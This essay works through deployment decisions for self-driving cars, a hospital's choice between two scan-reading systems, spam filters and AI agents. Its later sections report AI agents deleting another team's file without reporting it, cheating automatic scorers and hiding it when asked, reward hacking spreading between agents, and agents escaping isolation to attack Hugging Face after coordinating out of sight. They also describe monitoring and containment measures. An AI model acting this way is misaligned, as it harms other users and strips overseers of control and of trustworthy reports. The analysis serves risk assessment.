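Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect cars would lead to more deaths. They simulated hundreds of possible futures to compare allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all the futures, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. Waymo cites the study when explaining why companies shouldn't hold back their cars until the technology is perfect.

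Self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than the drivers they replace still save lives every year. Experience on the road may also help engineers improve the cars sooner, especially if the engineers can explain the crashes.

Traffic kills roughly 40,000 Americans a year. Suppose automated cars do a tenth of the driving, on which human drivers would cause 4,000 deaths a year. If the automated cars are 10% safer, they would cause 3,600 deaths, saving 400 lives a year. Waiting ten years to deploy them would therefore result in 4,000 more deaths.

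Now suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of an update that makes every car 100 times as deadly, causing nearly 1,000 extra deaths a day. If the company stopped the fleet within a day, this risk would add about 10 expected deaths a year, far fewer than the 400 lives saved. The defect would have to last about 41 days to cancel the benefit. A disaster might also lead the government to ban automated cars for ten years, which would result in another 4,000 deaths, but at a 1% chance this adds only 40 expected deaths a year.

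A less noticeable defect could be worse for RAND's argument. If an update only doubled the death rate, it would cause about 10 extra deaths a day, scattered across the country, and might go unnoticed for a year. By then it would have caused 3,600 extra deaths. At a 1% chance per year, the expected toll is only 36 deaths a year, but at 11% it cancels the benefit of the safer cars. An 11% chance isn't absurd for software that changes many times a year, and the school-bus defect shows that a known fault can persist after the first attempt to fix it. But cars that reduced deaths by 82%, as Waymo's have reduced injury crashes, would save about 3,280 lives a year in this example. Doubling their death rate would add only about 720 deaths a year, so the cars would still save lives even if this happened every year.

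RAND's argument is therefore strong for a company with Waymo's record, and much weaker for a newcomer that is barely safer than human drivers and slow to notice its own defects. Regulators can reduce the danger by having companies release each update to a few cars first. If 1% of the fleet drives with the new software for a month, a defect that doubles the death rate would cause about three extra deaths instead of 300. That would be too few to reveal the defect, so the company would have to watch for more frequent warning signs, such as hard braking and minor collisions.

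### What regulators reacted to

Teoh and colleagues mention two crashes that were enough to shut down driverless programmes, the Cruise crash and one in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators eventually explained that crash too. Among other faults, Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver had been watching a phone.

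| Failure | Explanation when regulators acted | Repeated | Information withheld | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber kills a pedestrian, 2018 | Incomplete | No | No sign of it | Arizona suspended Uber's testing |
| Cruise drags a pedestrian, 2023 | Incomplete in public | No | Yes, according to the DMV | California suspended driverless permits |
| Waymos hit a towed pickup, 2023 | Known | Yes, within minutes | No sign of it | Recall, but service continued |
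| Waymos pass school buses, 2025–26 | Incomplete for later incidents | Many times | No sign of it | Recall and new query, but service continued |

Whether the errors could be explained does not seem to have decided any of these cases. Regulators still have not publicly explained why Waymo's cars kept passing buses after the repair, yet the service continues. They stopped Uber after a death, and Cruise after a serious injury and what the DMV considered a misleading account. Four cases are too few to separate these influences, especially since different agencies with different powers made the decisions. But they fit a pattern in which severe harm or concealment can stop a service, while repeated errors lead to an investigation and a demand for repairs.

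The clear rule about school buses also helped NHTSA act before anyone was hurt. Nobody needs to know how Waymo's software works to see that a car has passed a flashing stop arm, and the company can't easily argue that this was a reasonable choice. The lack of an explanation matters more later, when NHTSA has to decide whether a second repair will work after the first fell short.

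## A deployment decision worked through with numbers

NHTSA has to judge Waymo's second repair while the cars are carrying passengers. The hospital can compare A and B before either has read a scan for a patient. If it expects to keep the software for five years, the number of patients it should expect each system to harm is

the yearly sum of errors × (1 − catch rate) + chance of a hidden defect × number of people the defect would harm.

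With repair rates of 40% for A and 10% for B, A makes about 4,610 errors in five years and B about 4,100. If radiologists catch 70% of A's errors and 20% of B's, about 1,380 of A's errors and 3,280 of B's reach patients. A defect that would harm 5,000 people adds 50 to B's total at a 1% chance, or about 840 if an odd failure has raised the chance to 17%. Either way, the hospital should choose A. A might have the same kind of defect, but the chance of that would have to reach about 39% before B became the better choice.

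This calculation favours A by holding the catch rate at 70% while engineers repair the system. The rate would fall if they mostly removed errors that radiologists would have caught anyway, as they may. In the worst case, they remove only those errors until none are left. A would then harm 600 patients a year for three years, 432 in the fourth year and 259 in the fifth. The total is about 2,490, still well below B's 3,330.

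The calculation also assumes that radiologists use the software on every scan. If they misread 3% of scans on their own, ignoring B on 1,000 scans would harm about 22 more patients in the first year, so a loss of trust in B would increase A's advantage. Compensation mostly affects who pays for an injury rather than how many people are injured, so the hospital should account for it separately.

### Reversing the result

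Other hospitals could put different numbers into the same formula. The table shows the number of patients harmed in five years under different assumptions. B has a 1% chance of the defect unless the row gives a different figure.

| Assumptions | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,380 | 3,330 |
| A never improves | 3,000 | 3,330 |
| Retraining cuts B's errors by 30% a year | 1,380 | 2,270 |
| Radiologists catch 20% of either system's errors | 3,690 | 3,330 |
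| No reviewer | 4,610 | 4,150 |
| No reviewer, 17% chance of the defect | 4,610 | 4,940 |
| No reviewer, A's repair rate is 15% | 7,420 | 4,150 |
| No reviewer, A's repair rate is 15%, 17% chance of the defect | 7,420 | 4,940 |

The catch rate affects the result most. A does less harm than B even if engineers never repair anything, but it does more if radiologists catch less than about 28% of its errors. Without a reviewer, the two totals are close, and A becomes the better choice once the chance of the hidden defect passes about 10%. If A's repair rate is also only 15%, A causes about 7,420 harms and B causes 4,100 before any allowance for the defect. The chance of the defect would have to be 66% for the totals to be equal.

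These totals also determine how much weight an inexplicable error should get. In the first row, each error that A makes in its first year corresponds to about 0.7 harmed patients over five years, and each of B's to about 3.3, so one of B's errors counts as much as 4.8 of A's. Since A starts with twice as many errors, it is the better choice whenever this ratio is above two. With no reviewer, a 15% repair rate and a 1% chance of the defect, the ratio is only 1.1, so no fixed penalty for inexplicable errors could be right for both hospitals.

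### Measuring the assumptions

A hospital can estimate most of these numbers before it commits. A test on 9,500 of its own scans would produce about 190 errors by A and 95 by B. The hospital could mix 80 misread scans from each system into its radiologists' ordinary work, with the software's answer on the screen, and count how many they correct. If the catch rate were 70%, this would measure it to within about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough because the decision depends on whether A's rate is above 28%. Radiologists who meet more errors than usual may become more alert, though, so the measured rate is probably a little too high.

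To estimate the repair rate, the hospital could give A's engineers half of the 190 errors and hold back the rest. If the repaired version reads 40% of the held-back scans correctly, the repairs have fixed causes, not just individual scans. B's makers should get the same chance to retrain their system, and the hospital has to subtract any new errors that either repaired version makes from the errors it fixes. This trial measures one round of repairs, and later rounds will probably achieve less.

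The chance of a hidden defect is the hardest to measure, because a hidden defect is one the test missed. The hospital can look at how often similar products have been recalled, and test B on images taken on unfamiliar scanners or with altered settings. It will probably end up with a range, such as 0.5% to 5%. In the reviewed hospital, every value in that range leads to the same decision, so narrowing it isn't worth the money.

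### A rule for counting legibility

The hospital should accept extra errors in exchange for legibility only as far as it can identify and estimate a compensating benefit. Anyone who wants B's errors to count for more should be able to say whether the catch rate, the repair rate, the chance of a defect, or how often staff use the system changes, and the calculation should include each effect only once.

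Anyone who still thinks an inexplicable harm is worse in itself can add a weight for it and see whether the decision changes. With no reviewer and a 15% repair rate, a weight of 1.2 on B's errors raises its total from 4,150 to about 4,960, far below A's 7,420.

If nobody can put even a rough range on any of these effects, the hospital has only the measured error rates to go on and should choose B. Anyone who sees ignorance about B as a reason for caution is worried about hidden defects, and can work out how likely and how large a defect would have to be to change the answer. The chance would have to be 66%, which is a lot to assume about a system that has passed its tests.

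### Three settings

The case for A is strongest when a doctor reviews its output, because the doctor can catch more of its errors. That advantage disappears if the doctor is too busy to look, so a hospital that buys A for its explicable errors should also pay for the time needed to check the scans where those errors occur.

The calculation is different for a filter that handles a very large number of cases without review. Suppose a company filters a million messages a day for spam, and A misjudges 20,000 of them and B 10,000. Even if 70% of A's errors fall on 100,000 messages that staff can recognise in advance, checking those messages at ten seconds each would occupy about 35 people full-time. Few companies would pay for that to recover some newsletters. Three or four people could instead check a random 10,000 messages a day. They would normally find about 100 errors by B, give or take 20,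 so a defect that doubled the error rate would show up within a day.

B is the better filter unless its errors are much more damaging than A's. Predictable errors can be a disadvantage in spam filtering, because spammers who discover that A passes a certain kind of attachment will send more of that kind. They can probe B too, but may find less to exploit. Explicable errors matter more in a filter for job or loan applications, because the people it rejects are owed reasons.

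An agent that can delete files or send money needs a third kind of calculation, because noticing an error afterwards may not help. The security company Gray Swan includes such cases in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its public record of safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

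A few of an agent's failures can cause most of the harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. It grades 40.7% of them as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. If a significant incident does ten times as much harm as a minor one, and a severe one a hundred times as much, the severe 3.4% account for about 62% of the total harm. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model sorted them, and people are more likely to post about disasters, so the true share of severe failures could be much smaller. But you still can't estimate an agent's harm well from its failure rate without knowing how severe the failures are.

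Suppose a company gives an agent 100,000 tasks a year, 10,000 of which involve an irreversible action, and its staff can review 1,000 actions before the agent takes them. Agent A fails severely 68 times a year, but 60 of those failures occur in the 1,000 tasks that involve deleting shared files. If staff review those deletions and stop every bad one, eight severe failures remain. Agent B fails severely 34 times a year, but its failures are scattered across all 10,000 irreversible tasks, so reviewing 1,000 actions stops about three and leaves about 31. A company that could carefully review all 10,000 actions should prefer B, though people who review that many actions, nearly all of them harmless, may soon stop reading them.

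The formula does not account for cheating that spreads within a team of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models, which tested whether cheating to pass an automatic check spreads from one agent to another. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

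The catch rate treats a caught error as harmless, but a caught cheat that stays visible can produce more cheats. If each leads to m others on average, and m is below one, the total is

original cheats ÷ (1 − m),

so at m = 0.5 the number doubles. At one or above, cheating keeps spreading until it runs out of agents. A company that runs agents in teams should therefore remove rejected work from the shared record before other agents read it, whether or not anyone knows why the first agent cheated.

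### Ways round the choice

The hospital could run both systems on every scan and send only the disagreements to a radiologist. In the earlier example, A and B share 700 errors, A makes 1,300 others and B makes 300 others. If each reading is either "normal" or "suspicious", the systems disagree on 1,600 scans a year. A radiologist who misreads 3% of those makes 48 errors, for a total of about 750, compared with 1,000 for B alone. These scans may be unusually hard, but the arrangement still beats B unless the radiologist misreads about 19% or more of them. It also needs far fewer human readings than sending A's 10,000 recognisable scans to radiologists, an option that left 900 errors. It requires no explanations, but it does depend on the two systems failing on different scans, and the hospital would have to pay for both.

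Staged release limits the harm from a hidden defect. Suppose the defect would harm 5,000 people in a year of full use. If B reads a tenth of the scans for the first month, the defect harms about 42 people. B would normally make about eight errors on those 833 scans, but with the defect it would make about 50, an increase that is easy to notice if someone counts the errors. Radiologists should therefore read all 833 scans independently, since waiting for patients to fall ill would take too long. The missed cancers at Johns Hopkins came to light after a median of 239 days. Staged release doesn't protect against a defect that appears only after a later scanner update, so each major update needs its own trial.

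OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time, in stages in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first. Paying ChatGPT users and cloud customers were next, according to *GPT-6 Astra Crosses a New Capability Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes stages that begin before release, with isolated environments for research, then alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, then further safeguards against misuse and misalignment for external use.

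Isolation is a form of containment, like the steel box round the 787's battery. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, halts the work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and can stop the output of research runs within 35 seconds of an instruction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

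The hospital should also decide in advance when it will withdraw a system, because it will be tempted to overreact after a frightening failure and to do nothing after an expensive purchase. B makes about 83 errors in an average month of its first year. A sound system would almost never exceed a limit of 120 confirmed errors a month by chance, while the defect would add more than 400. Confirmation can take months, so the hospital also needs a quicker sign, such as a sudden change in the share of scans that B flags as suspicious. It should also write down the conditions for reinstating B. If nobody finds the cause of the failure, a safeguard that doesn't depend on knowing the cause could be enough.

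OpenAI's response to an incident in July 2026 is an example. During a cybersecurity test, its agents escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, after introducing stricter isolation, wider monitoring and stronger alignment training. The restart depended on these measures, which would be useful even if OpenAI never fully understood why the agents had behaved as they did.

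A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, or safety cases, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards and investigating misalignment incidents. The company admits it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

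### What frontier developers and testers weigh

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI gave up a model that was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing the Wall Street Journal).

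The decision took into account the kind of failure. Failing at more tasks would only have made the model a disappointing product. Deception is worse because it lowers the catch rate, and exceeding instructions can raise the harm per failure, especially in a model that people buy so they can leave it unattended. Frequency mattered too, since Jain spoke of high levels of deception and the company of a "bar" that the model had not met. OpenAI seems to have chosen what to test for by the kind of failure, then used the rate to decide whether the model passed. Jain's reasons concerned what the model did, not whether anyone could explain it, so the decision is no evidence that OpenAI penalises failures for being inexplicable.

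Gray Swan's cheating score is closer to a pure error rate. It is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be chance, but the differences near the top are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. The score combines three kinds of cheating, which Faisal lists as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. A run in which an agent edits a test therefore counts the same as one in which it destroys another team's file.

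Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so a company that wants an agent to manage files can give most weight to environments in which agents could destroy something. It should also look at the tracker's other tests, because the ranking depends on which failures concern the company most. Google's newest Gemini models cheat more than OpenAI's but are among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read.

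Frequent cheating on harmless tasks may also be a warning about dangerous ones. Cawley (2026) states this view in its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Research that Anthropic published in August, which Faisal mentions, gives it some support. Models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. We can still only guess how much a given cheating rate should raise the estimate of serious harm.

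An agent's cheating rate doesn't show whether it admits to cheating. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Admissions matter because they affect how much cheating people catch. If one agent cheats in 4% of runs and admits it nine times out of ten, 0.4% of its runs contain hidden cheating. An agent that cheats in 1% of runs and never admits it has more than twice as many such runs, although it would look better if the two were compared only on cheating rate.
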